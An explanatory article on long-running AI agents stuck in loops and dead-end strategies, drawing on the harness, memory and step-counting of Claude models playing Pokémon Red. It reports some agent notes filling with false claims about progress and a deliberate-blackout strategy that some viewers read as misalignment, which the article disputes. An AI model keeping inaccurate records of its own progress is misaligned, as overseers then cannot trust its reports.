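# Long-running AI agents stuck in loops and dead-end strategies

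## How a long-running agent works and what it means to be stuck

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools for hours, days or months, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. Such agents sometimes stop making progress but keep working. In the video game Pokémon Red, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or some 8,000 steps, circling a gym, a building it had to enter to win a badge. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an account by a regular viewer of the public stream, describes how the agent walked past the small tree it had to cut down to get in and tried to cut through the roof instead.

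The game still accepted the button presses, and the model kept looking for a way in. ("Looking for" and "believing", applied to a model, are shorthand for what it writes in its reasoning and what it then does.) How software lets a language model take actions helps explain how this can last for 8,000 steps.

### The working cycle

A language model on its own turns text and images into text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program called the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the part that calls the model and routes its requests to the tools that carry them out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, also includes memory and error recovery in the harness. It reports that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. So when an agent gets stuck, the fault may lie in the model, the harness, or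 how the two work together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model first requests the file's current text.

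An agent playing a game works the same way, with a screenshot in place of command output. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes what viewers of an earlier Claude model saw: a paragraph of reasoning, a button press, a new look at the game, and then more reasoning. In one paragraph, the model noted that a wild Zubat had appeared on the way to a set of coordinates and concluded that it should flee to save its resources. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it doesn't see the character walking or hear the character bump into a tree.

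One round of reading, reasoning and acting is a step. Developers define steps differently, so one harness may send a single button press per step and another a whole sequence. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* points out that even Claude's Pokémon harness has changed fairly often. The figure of 8,000 steps therefore gives a sense of scale, but it should not be compared closely with a count from another project.

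Engineers usually call the working cycle "the agent loop", but "loop" is also the ordinary word for one way of being stuck. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how the first kind of loop can become the second. A healthy cycle runs until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit, but without an effective limit it can run endlessly. Common software frameworks for agents therefore let developers cap the number of rounds. A cap saves money, but it applies equally to a stuck agent and to one that is three days into useful work.

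### Why a long run needs summaries and notes

The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the harness keeps adding to the prompt whatever the model should take into account about the run so far. But every model has a context window, a limit on the text and images it can take into account at one time. Developers measure this limit in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for older ones, including Opus 4.5. Instructions, tool results, images and the model's new output all count toward the limit.

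A long run fills the context window quickly. If each step added 1,000 tokens for a screenshot and a paragraph of reasoning, Opus 4.5's window would fill after 200 steps and a million-token window after 1,000. The 8,000 steps at the gym would come to eight million tokens.

Larger context windows have helped less than people hoped. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that when windows jumped from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, the advice was to put everything in and let the model sort it out. But long contexts have problems of their own. In one, which Breunig calls context distraction, the model relies too much on the accumulated history and too little on what it learned in training. Recall also gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the models' architecture and training. Models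 relate every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and they are trained on fewer long sequences than short ones. An agent may therefore use its history badly even when all of it fits in the window.

Developers rely on two substitutes for memory. The first is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarize the history as it nears the limit, then opens a new window that begins with the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. The second is notes, which the agent writes to storage outside the window and rereads later. Claude's notes in Pokémon have included maps of explored areas and lists of which attacks work against which opponents.

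Both methods require choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such choices as irreversible and a possible cause of failure, because it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. For example, the summary "searched the east side, no entrance" is short and sensible, but if there was a tree on the east side, the summary leaves it out. Storing the full record elsewhere reduces this risk, provided the agent goes back to the right part of it.

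Notes can also preserve false information. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that one wrong assumption in a note can wreck progress for days, and compares the agent to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. The comparison fits because such a person cannot spot a false note by comparing it with their own memory. They would have to check the note against the world, and they have no reason to do so when it is written confidently.

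### Loops

An agent is stuck in a loop when it repeatedly returns to the same situation or action without making progress. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that a program can check. A step counts as looping if its tool call and result exactly match those of an earlier step in the run, which means the step has told the agent nothing new.

In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It has one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent searches, gets a server's coordinates, and searches again without marking the server. Since the server is still unmarked, the tool returns the same coordinates, and the agent makes the same search a third time. Repeating a call is harmless in itself. If the agent had marked the server first, the same search would have returned a different server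 and would not have counted as a loop.

The *DeLoop* experiments also connect loops to lost memory. On CodeGym, a collection of tasks that agents solve through sequences of tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. The researchers then took 300 of these histories and deleted the record of the latest completed call from a copy of each. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record in place and 48.8% without it.

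Forgetting doesn't explain all of the repetition. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call that was still in its window word for word. The link between summarising and looping also isn't limited to this small model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, looped 2.9 times as often in runs where summarising took place. A small model with a tiny memory budget may still be a limited guide to the agents people leave running for days.

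Runs with a loop also fail more often, at an average rate of 59.5% across six models, compared with 33.4% for runs without one. Hard tasks may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both the loops and the failures.

Exact matching works better for tool calls than for games. A player can have a good reason to repeat both the action and the view, such as walking back down the same street to heal a team. Exact matching can also miss a player who keeps circling a building, because the path may differ slightly each time and no step may ever repeat exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes a pattern in which the agent alternates between two states, so no step matches the one just before it.

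### Dead-end strategies

A dead-end strategy is a plan that cannot reach the goal, however well the agent carries it out. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant that has permanently closed. The agent calls the restaurant, tries its booking page, sends an email and searches for a reservation service that lists it. Each action and result is new, so a loop detector would not flag anything.

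A loop is visible in the record of the run, but recognising a dead end requires knowledge from outside it, in this case that the restaurant has closed. The agent usually lacks that knowledge. According to Chen and colleagues' *Horizon Gap* survey, the central risk of planning before acting is that the agent commits early to a plan it cannot carry out. Plans made before any contact with the environment often break constraints that the agent discovers only after it starts work.

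The two failures can occur together, as they did at the gym. The agent was in a loop because it kept walking the same circle, and its strategy was a dead end because it was searching for an open path when the only way in led through a tree. A rule against repeating the route would have ended the loop but not changed the plan, so the agent could have gone on looking for open paths somewhere else.

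### Slow progress and single blunders

Plenty of useful work looks repetitive. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives an example in which Claude notes that it has spent 1,234 steps training its Pokémon in one area, and that its Pikachu has gained 8 levels towards a target of 10. An observer who saw only the battles might think Claude was stuck in a loop, but the level count shows that it is making slow progress.

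*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* turns this idea into a test called progress detection, in which the harness treats an agent as stuck if its state has not changed for k steps. The result depends on the size of k and on what counts as state. An agent circling a gym changes state constantly if state means the character's position, but if state means badges won, even an agent making steady progress looks stuck for days. Searching is also hard to judge, because ruling out a wall is progress the first time but becomes a loop if the agent forgets the result and searches the wall again.

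A single blunder is different from being stuck. If an agent flees from a battle it would have won, or overwrites the wrong file, but sees the result and carries on, the damage is limited to that move. A blunder can start a stuck period, for instance when the agent writes a misreading into its notes, but whether the agent is stuck depends on what it does over the hundreds of steps that follow.

### Rating a step and scoring a run

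There are two common ways to judge an agent. An outcome score measures the result of the whole run, such as badges won, money held or tests passed. A step rating is a score that a person or a model gives a single action, based on what is visible at that point.

Developers want ratings for individual steps because most tasks give only one score, at the very end. Training often works by rewarding a model for what it did well, and a single score makes it hard to tell which few decisions produced the result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem, known as credit assignment. It gets worse as runs get longer, since a failed run of 8,000 steps gets one score for 8,000 decisions, most of which may have been fine.

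*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a second model, called a process reward model, to rate each step by what happened immediately afterwards. The reward for a step is o + (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m, where o is the outcome of the whole run and r₁ to rₘ are separate ratings of that step. A step can therefore receive some reward even if the run fails.

Human ratings are expensive to collect, and one well-known study of mathematical reasoning used 800,000 of them. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a cheaper method, asking a general-purpose model to judge each step directly. Other methods rate a step by how similar runs ended, which uses information that was unavailable when the agent acted. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AdaStep* that such estimates can be unreliable, since what follows a step also depends on later actions and on chance.

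A step in a long run is harder to judge than a line in a mathematical proof, which can often be checked against the lines above it. The step's worth may depend on things the rater can't see, such as a tree just off the screen or forty earlier visits to the same wall. At the gym, one step might have been to conclude that there was no opening on this side and try the next. A rater who saw only that screen and that paragraph of reasoning would have little reason to mark the step down, since a sensible player would try the next side too. A run can therefore fail even when most of its steps look acceptable.

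## Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Pokémon Red, 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and began livestreaming its attempt to play through Pokémon Red on Twitch. Viewers could read the model's reasoning while it was stuck, sometimes for days. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, got past these obstacles and finished the game in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

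### Hershey's experiment

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, started the project in June 2024 to practise building them himself. It gradually became a way to measure new models. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview from the stream's first days, he points out that most tests of language models check a single answer to a single prompt, and that ten hours of work is hard to grade. Ten hours of Pokémon is easy to grade by checking whether the player has earned a new badge.

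Hershey deliberately limited the help he gave Claude. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did. His harness gave the model tools to press buttons, walk the character to a chosen point on the visible screen (the navigator), and edit its own notes. With each new screenshot, the harness also supplied the character's location and the team's health, which it read from the game's memory. Claude needed this information because it saw the game's pixel art poorly. In Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, Hershey warns that viewers will see Claude try to walk into walls.

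The stream counted steps as "actions", each of which could include several button presses. Every 30 actions, Claude summarised what it had just done. After three days, the counter stood at 16,884, which implies roughly 560 summaries. Anything Claude would need much later had to go into the notes.

In *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Liu describes another component, the critic. After each summary, this second instance of the model checked the notes for contradictions and for outdated or missing entries, then sent its comments to the player. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the critic also had instructions for getting the player out of common failures.

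Claude also had standing instructions. According to Liu, Anthropic described them as mostly tips about the tools, with reminders that Claude should use its notes and not trust its own knowledge. This was reasonable advice, since Claude's memories of Pokémon from training were often misleading, but it probably also made false notes harder to correct.

### The rules that matter

The player walks a character through towns, roads and caves, and uses a team of creatures called Pokémon to fight. Eight bosses, called gym leaders, each award a badge. A Pokémon that runs out of health faints, and the player can heal it at a building called a Pokémon Center. If the whole team faints, the player "blacks out" and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center they visited.

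Early in the game, a road called Route 4 leads to Mt. Moon, a cave with a few floors joined by ladders. There is a Pokémon Center just outside the entrance. The road, still called Route 4, continues on the far side of the cave to Cerulean City, where the player can win the second badge. The cave is the only way from the first part of the road to the second.

The next city, Vermilion, is south of Cerulean. To get there, the player has to walk through a burgled house and out the back, but a policeman blocks the house until the player has visited Bill, a character who lives north of Cerulean. The player can jump down the ledges south of the house but can't climb back up.

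### Mt. Moon and the search for a way south

According to accounts of the stream, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon in its first public attempt and 69 hours in its second. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an article from March 2025, calls these attempts Run #2 and Run #3 because it counts an early test run as the first. Several viewers left the test run out of their numbering. The 69 hours cover the whole Mt. Moon area, including long searches of the road outside the entrance.

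Claude went in circles inside the cave. It tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten, searched solid walls for exits, and kept taking a nearby dead end instead of the longer route that led out. It took notes on all this, but kept repeating its mistakes. One viewer saw a note that Claude had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, yet Claude tried the wall again whenever it came into view.

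The same viewer noticed that Claude was drawn to whatever its notes mentioned most. When it finally reached a ladder it had rarely seen, it ran back to check where the first ladder went, despite having seen that ladder hundreds of times. Exploring should favor unfamiliar places, and Claude's note-taking made the problem worse. A commenter under *Research Notes*, an anonymous developer's account of running several models on the game, explains that Claude wrote at length about its wrong ideas while it was struggling, but wrote perhaps one line once it did the right thing, because the solution then seemed easy. The places where it had failed most therefore took up the most room in its memory.

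In its first attempt, Claude got out of Mt. Moon and won the second badge, but never got past Cerulean City. It didn't work out that it had to talk to Bill. It walked in circles, kept entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. According to one viewer, its notes by then were almost entirely false claims about its progress and how to continue, and it had become fixated on the city's southern wall.

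Searching the south was sensible, since Vermilion is in that direction, but it was a dead-end strategy because nothing Claude did there could open the way until it had gone north. An early note from Cerulean, which Liu reproduces, lists the bridge on the road to Bill among the places to find, but this plan evidently didn't lead Claude to the conversation it needed. The stream's administrator remarked that some runs are just cursed and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. The attempt ended at 35,000 actions.

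### The blackout strategy

For the second attempt, the developers gave Claude a new memory system of separate text files it could open, edit and archive. Mills's *The Blackout Strategy* explains how these files helped create a new problem.

About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle and blacked out by accident. It woke up at the Pokémon Center outside the entrance it had used, but concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements and deleted its notes on the routes through the cave, which it would not have needed on the far side.

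Claude was right that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, and the first part of the road is also called Route 4, which made the mistake easier to believe. It looked for the way to the city but found only rock. After bumping into walls for a while, it wandered back into Mt. Moon and decided that it must have gone backwards. It reasoned that if it couldn't find an exit, the best option was to lose a battle on purpose, let the game return it to the Pokémon Center, and walk to Cerulean from there.

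Blacking out always returned Claude to the entrance, which sometimes undid real progress towards the exit. Mills counted at least eight deliberate blackouts in a row. By then Claude had written a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", which it relied on more than any of its other files.

Mills reports that Claude celebrated each time it woke up at the Pokémon Center. This helps explain why Claude kept believing, wrongly, that the Center was on the far side of the cave. Losing a battle would have taken Claude to the Center whichever side it was on. Claude could have discovered the mistake only from the missing road, but it treated that as a reason to search harder.

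Claude corrected other mistakes quickly. Liu describes it standing in front of an ordinary house in Cerulean that it had noted was the Pokémon Center. Trying to go in tested this belief immediately. Nothing happened, and within a few steps Claude realised its error.

Some viewers saw the deliberate fainting as a sign of misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Mills disagrees and compares it to greedy hill-climbing, a search method that always takes the step that looks best at the moment and so can get stuck short of the best solution. That comparison fits the record better, because Claude was trying throughout to reach Cerulean City, as Hershey wanted. Engadget described the blackouts as a novel way to escape the cave, but they got Claude out at the wrong end.

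At first, the critic made things worse by strongly supporting the claim that Claude had already beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to go straight to Cerulean. A reader of Mills's article suggested asking a fresh copy of the model, with little context, whether the plan sounded sensible. The critic was a second copy, but its job was to review the notes, which listed the cave as cleared.

Later, the critic correctly identified that Claude was stuck in a loop. According to a viewer, Claude then decided to go through Mt. Moon, and it reached Cerulean City at the 69-hour mark. Another viewer had earlier put its chances of questioning the belief at basically zero. It isn't clear why the critic caught the problem this time, though the growing record of failed searches may have helped. *Research Notes* reports similarly mixed results with another critic, which sometimes picked up a false belief from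 the player and repeated it, but helped more often than it hurt.

Mills concludes more broadly that extra software around a model removes some ways of getting stuck and creates others, so the remedy is a better model. The new files seemed to make Claude's exploration a little more efficient, but they also preserved the blackout strategy. The drop from 78 hours to 69 is weak evidence that they helped overall, since it compares only two attempts.

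### Over the ledge, and back to the cave

Back in Cerulean, Claude had to find the way south through the burgled house. It had marked the house as explored in its notes without looking at the back half, where the exit was. Because of this note, it missed the exit for days.

Claude got through after dozens of hours. According to van der Velde's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*, it then saw a character standing outside the gym and jumped down a ledge to talk to them, which put it back in the city. Talking to characters is usually a good idea in this game because they give hints, and someone who saw only that screen might have approved. But Claude had almost certainly spoken to this one before.

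The jump was a single mistake, and a player who remembered the route could have walked through the house again. Claude instead ended up in a back garden on the west side of the city. At one point it stood next to the garden's exit, thought for a few moments and went west, where it got stuck against a barrier by the river.

Claude eventually reached Vermilion, where it had to board a ship, the SS Anne, whose captain would give it the ability to cut down small trees. It took days to find the ship and then couldn't get on. It had been told to walk "up the gangplank" and had written down that it should press up near the ship, but the entrance was down on the screen. Once aboard, it mistook several other characters for the captain and talked to them for hours. It also kept leaving the ship because something a passenger had said seemed important.

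By April, Claude was back in Mt. Moon. More than 100 times, it tried to cross the cave, got stuck, and had one of its Pokémon dig a way out, which returned it to the start. This was quicker than the blackout strategy but had much the same effect. *Research Notes* attributes the run's failure mainly to Claude's poor vision, because the way forward was behind a tree it had to cut down and it couldn't tell that tree from the ordinary ones around it.

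### The published chart and the public run

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), made the model look like a better player. A chart in the post plots the milestones each Claude model reached against the number of actions it took. Claude 3.0 Sonnet failed to leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions, or roughly 140 hours of play. The post also describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as very good at trying multiple strategies and questioning previous assumptions.

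The first public attempt used the same 35,000 actions and won two badges. By mid-April, the second had taken about 215,000 actions and won three. Its last notable gain, a move that lights up dark caves, had come at about 118,000 actions, and it had made little progress in the roughly 97,000 actions and 500 hours since.

This doesn't show that the chart was wrong. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that the time Claude needed to leave Mt. Moon varied wildly depending on where it happened to wander, and estimates that a rigorous test would take at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year. The harness also changed between attempts.

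The claim about questioning assumptions needs more qualification. Hershey was more careful when he told Engadget that the model would still believe a guess for hours and make dumb decisions in the meantime, whereas earlier models would have carried on more or less forever. His comparison with the earlier models, which all got stuck very early in the game, holds up. In the public attempts, though, Claude gave up the blackout strategy only after the critic intervened, and it stayed fixated on Cerulean's southern wall until the attempt ended.

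### Do children get stuck in the same places?

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* called Claude worse at the game than a six-year-old, and a commenter objected that children get stuck in it too. At eight or nine, the commenter couldn't find the way out of the first room, where the player has to stand on a rug and press down. The picture doesn't make this obvious, and enough other players had the same trouble that a remake of the game made the rug stick out. Another player, as a child, thought the game was lost when their team fainted at Mt. Moon, so they deleted the saved file and started again. In The Information's *Anthropic's Secret Trick for Measuring Claude* (2025), Brown recalls getting stuck in Mt. Moon at age eight.

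The objection does weaken some easy comparisons. Games seem intuitive to people partly because designers test them on players until the players stop getting stuck. The article's figure of 26 hours for an average human to finish Pokémon Red comes from a website of players' completion times, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Unlike Claude, children can also ask a parent or look up the answer.

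But a player can get stuck in the same places as Claude without repeating the same mistake as often. The child who deleted the saved file misread a blackout at least as badly as Claude did, but acted on the mistake only once. Another commenter had played Pokémon games as a child without knowing any English, pressing buttons to see what they did, and for a time wrongly believed that healing potions were useless. Even so, this player recalled that after about five failures of the same kind, you suspect that something is wrong and try something else. Claude had its whole team faint on purpose at least eight times, and later dug its way out of the same cave more than 100 times.

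These accounts are adults' memories of childhood, and nobody tested how a six-year-old would do in 69 hours of play without help. The first commenter later conceded that "worse than a 9-year-old" would have been hard to dispute. The commenter also suggested considering Claude's executive function, the ability to plan and change goals, separately from its poor vision and memory, and guessed that its executive function might already be at or above human level.

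The blackout strategy is evidence against that guess. Vision can't have been the main cause, since the harness gave Claude its location as text. Poor memory contributed, because Claude had deleted its notes on the cave. But Claude also had a written record of the strategy and used the strategy again, even though it had never reached Cerulean that way.

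## Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in Pokémon Red

The next four Claude models to try Pokémon Red after 3.7 Sonnet all stopped at the same two places: the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, and the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement in the same city. They reached these places faster but got no further. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first to get past both.

Changes to the harness helped Opus 4.5 in the Hideout. The floor there has arrow tiles that send the player spinning across the room, and Claude's navigator tool used to step on them by accident. According to the developer's list of changes, quoted by Levine, a commenter on the stream, the model could not have realized this was happening. For Opus 4.5, the navigator avoided the arrows, and the harness waited for the character to stop moving before taking the next screenshot. Earlier models therefore probably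 spent some of their months in the Hideout because of the harness.

### Erika's gym and the arrow tiles

Opus 4.5 circled Erika's gym for about 8,000 steps, looking for an open path. It knew that getting in had something to do with Cut, the ability that removes small trees. On one pass it walked by the tree it needed to cut, which was clearly on the screen. Minutes later, after giving up on an open path, it spotted the tree on its way back.

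After a long search, Claude gave up on the gym and went to the Rocket Hideout, which the game allows players to do first. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately, though it then needed a few hours to notice the trees inside the gym that fence off Erika. The model had not changed, but its context window no longer held a long record of looking for a gap in a wall, which may be why the break helped.

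Claude spent about 9,000 of the steps in between at one spot in the Hideout. It was looking for an elevator, which was to its right, but the only way to make progress was to step on one of two arrow tiles to its left. Claude visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. Near the elevator, it also mistook some green boxes for the arrows and kept trying to step on them, though it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere.

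Claude's search for the elevator also affected what it reported seeing. After hours, it said it had found the elevator when it was looking at a pair of tables. Another time it mistook a grey wall for the elevator, although it had correctly identified the real one earlier. The viewer who recorded these episodes compares them to inattentional blindness, as in the experiment where people counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. The viewer thinks the model's attention mechanisms filter out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. This is a guess about the model's internals, but it fits both the tree and the arrows.

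The harness change may have made things slightly worse, because it gave the arrows the same label as obstacles and Claude had to step on an arrow. The viewer instead blames Claude's attention. The elevators Claude invented support that view, since no label would explain them.

### Silph Co.

For a while, Opus 4.5 rarely seemed to get stuck. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, while 3.7 Sonnet had spent days there. It was better at detecting its own repetition and trying something else. But it detected repetition mainly within its context window, and the next obstacle was too big to fit in that window.

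Silph Co. is an office tower with many floors and many locked doors. The player needs a Card Key to open them, and the key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them, even though the harness marked each one with a text label. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it tended to dismiss it as an unimportant character.

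Claude searched the tower for weeks, rechecking the same floors, but it could not succeed while it ruled out the kind of object it was looking for. A player who picks up a few items soon learns that some are useful. Claude walked past them, so it never got the evidence that would have changed its mind.

Viewers' reports from different times are consistent about how long Claude spent in Silph Co. It arrived after about 29,000 steps and was still inside at 48,854, nearly 20,000 steps later, according to an account from December 2025. A later retrospective put the full stay at just over 50,000 steps, which means Claude left at around 79,000. By early 2026, a follow-up post reported that it was several obstacles further on, at 230,000 steps. The step counts for those obstacles total well under the roughly 151,000 steps in between.

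The episode ended when Claude picked up the key on one trip through the building, apparently without any insight. Viewers could not tell why, and many had given up hope by then.

One viewer had expected a stuck player to get bored. A person would run as far as possible in every direction and try everything they found, whereas Claude would stand still, think for a long time, move one square up, think again and move one square down. The viewer wondered whether some equivalent of boredom would help a model avoid loops. But boredom depends on remembering that you have done something many times, and Claude could remember that only if it kept count in its notes.

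### The Safari Zone and the Cinnabar mansion

Viewers had expected the Safari Zone to be worse. It is a large park that removes the player after about 500 paces, so a confused player has to keep restarting from the gate. The player needs to find Surf there, an ability for crossing water, and a set of gold teeth, which a character outside exchanges for Strength, the ability to push boulders.

Opus 4.5 searched the park area by area, wrote down where it had been, and found Surf, which it thought was what it needed, in about 8,000 steps. It left without the gold teeth, which were lying on the ground nearby, even though it had mentioned them before. Much later it realised that it needed the teeth to get Strength, and because its notes were good, it was able to go straight back for them.

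The next big obstacle was a ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island, where the player has to find the key to the seventh gym. Pressing a switch in the mansion opens some barriers and closes others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch controlled which barriers. It kept writing down wrong information and then relying on it. The mansion took about 112,000 steps, more than twice as many as Silph Co.

Claude used much the same method in the Safari Zone, where it worked, and in the mansion, where it failed. One difference is that the Safari Zone doesn't change, so a note like "searched the north-east, no exit" stays true. In the mansion, pressing a switch changes which corridors are blocked, so a note like "the corridor is blocked" can be accurate when Claude writes it and false ten steps later, unless it includes the position of the switches. To search the mansion exhaustively, Claude also has to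 search the same corridors again for each position of the switches. This is probably not the whole explanation, since many of the notes were wrong from the start.

Claude eventually found the key, but the viewer who described the episode compared it to infinite monkeys finally typing Shakespeare. The gym, the arrow tiles, Silph Co. and the mansion together took about 179,000 of the run's first 230,000 steps.

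The follow-up post concludes that persistence is very effective, because Claude kept getting through after viewers had repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked the developer to step in. That is true of Pokémon Red, where the player can't permanently lose and has unlimited time. It is less clear that persistence deserves the credit for a search that ended by accident. Claude carried on at Silph Co. in the same way whether or not it had any reason to expect success, and someone paying for each step might reasonably have stopped it.

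### Victory Road

After the eighth badge, a cave called Victory Road leads to the game's final battles. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches, each a round mark on one tile, to open barriers deeper in the cave. Opus 4.5 got this far but couldn't solve the puzzles. Two weeks later, in February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the developer restarted the game with the new model.

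Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 took around 200,000. Better notes were probably part of the reason. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the files that two models had written after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only reached the second town, and its 31 files mostly recorded what characters had said. Two of them were nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders, including one that listed lessons from its own failures. One lesson, which Opus 4.5 had missed for 9,000 steps, was to try every entry point to an arrow maze, because different ones lead to different places.

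Another entry recorded that a wall was solid, with the coordinates of the stretch Claude had tested and the step at which it finished testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also made notes about walls it had thoroughly checked, but went back to them anyway. A note with coordinates is easier to trust, and easier to correct if part of it is wrong.

Memory also improved outside Pokémon. On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web, Anthropic let models summarise their own history and gave them different amounts of room to do so. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. A stronger model would score higher anyway, but Sonnet 4.5's flat result suggests that extra room helps only a model that can choose what to keep.

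None of this got Opus 4.6 through Victory Road, where it stayed for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had more possible positions, so this method became slower and slower, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

### Could Opus 4.6 see the switch?

According to the retrospective on these runs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 failed because they couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.7 had better vision, so it could see them, and it finished the game.

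Another viewer who had followed the runs disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6, and perhaps Opus 4.5, could see that one tile looked different from the others. The model came up with several ideas about what the tile might be but gave it strangely little attention. Often it assumed the tile was an item and ignored it, as it usually did with items. At other times it concluded that the tile was floor decoration. A few times it said the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also noted what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

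If the viewer remembers this correctly, the simple explanation can't be right, because a model that can't see a switch can't write a useful description of one. Claude often didn't think to look for the target before pushing the boulder. Sometimes it said it should, but then it noticed a ladder or an unexplored corner and went back to testing random positions. The viewer points out that a child playing in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either. The child would at least remember what items look like, and so could rule out that a switch was an item. Claude sometimes ruled this out too, but still dismissed the one odd tile in a room where it was looking for somewhere to put a boulder.

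Opus 4.7's trouble with one boulder puzzle also counts against a purely visual explanation. It had identified a switch to the left from its notes and a saved screenshot, but it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

Vision still mattered. Opus 4.7 saw the switches consistently, while Opus 4.6 noticed them only some of the time, and having to rediscover a target on every visit slows progress. Showing Opus 4.6 a single screenshot and asking what the round mark might be wouldn't settle the dispute, even if it answered correctly, because these models' vision seems to get worse when they are looking for something else. Viewers of the stream can't tell whether Claude is unable to see a tile or just isn't considering it.

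A model that keeps its notes short has to decide what it will no longer need, and Opus 4.6 deleted the description of the one thing it was looking for. Anthropic presents its short, organised set of files as an improvement over 31 messy ones, which it was for most of the game.

### Digging out

Dig is a move that returns the player to a cave's entrance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used it more than 100 times at Mt. Moon. The move is dangerous for Claude because it is a sensible choice for a player who is lost and low on health.

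A player who uses Dig to leave a cave with puzzles has to solve them again as well as walk back, because the boulders return to where they started whenever the player leaves. A person would remember the solutions and redo them in minutes, but Claude had to find them in its notes. If it had solved a puzzle by trying every tile, it might not have had much of a solution to write down. Viewers describe a pattern in which Claude became confused, used Dig to get out, lost its progress and then faced the same confusion again.

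By luck, Opus 4.7 never had the option of using Dig. When it found the item that teaches the move, its team was already full and none of its Pokémon could learn it. It later threw the item away to make space in its bag. Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. One calls Dig kryptonite for the Claude models. Another thinks Dig would only have wasted time, since Opus 4.7's notes were good enough to solve the boulder puzzles again, which it did several times.

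### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

The developer gave Opus 4.7 two new tools. One let it zoom in on part of the screen, presumably because of the trouble with the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. The other let it save screenshots.

Saved screenshots helped with a kind of mistake that written notes tend to preserve. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones, but in the version on the stream all the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. Claude walked past the Pokémon Center, whose sign reads "Poké", and decided from the roof that it was the shop. When it then came across a building with "Mart" on the sign, it was briefly confused, looked at its screenshot and concluded that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center. The screenshot still showed the first building's sign, whereas a note saying only "shop" would have left Claude with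 two shops and no way to tell which label was wrong.

Opus 4.7 also gave up on failing approaches sooner. In Silph Co. it had the Card Key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the key. It left, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back. Opus 4.5 had spent over 50,000 steps in the same building.

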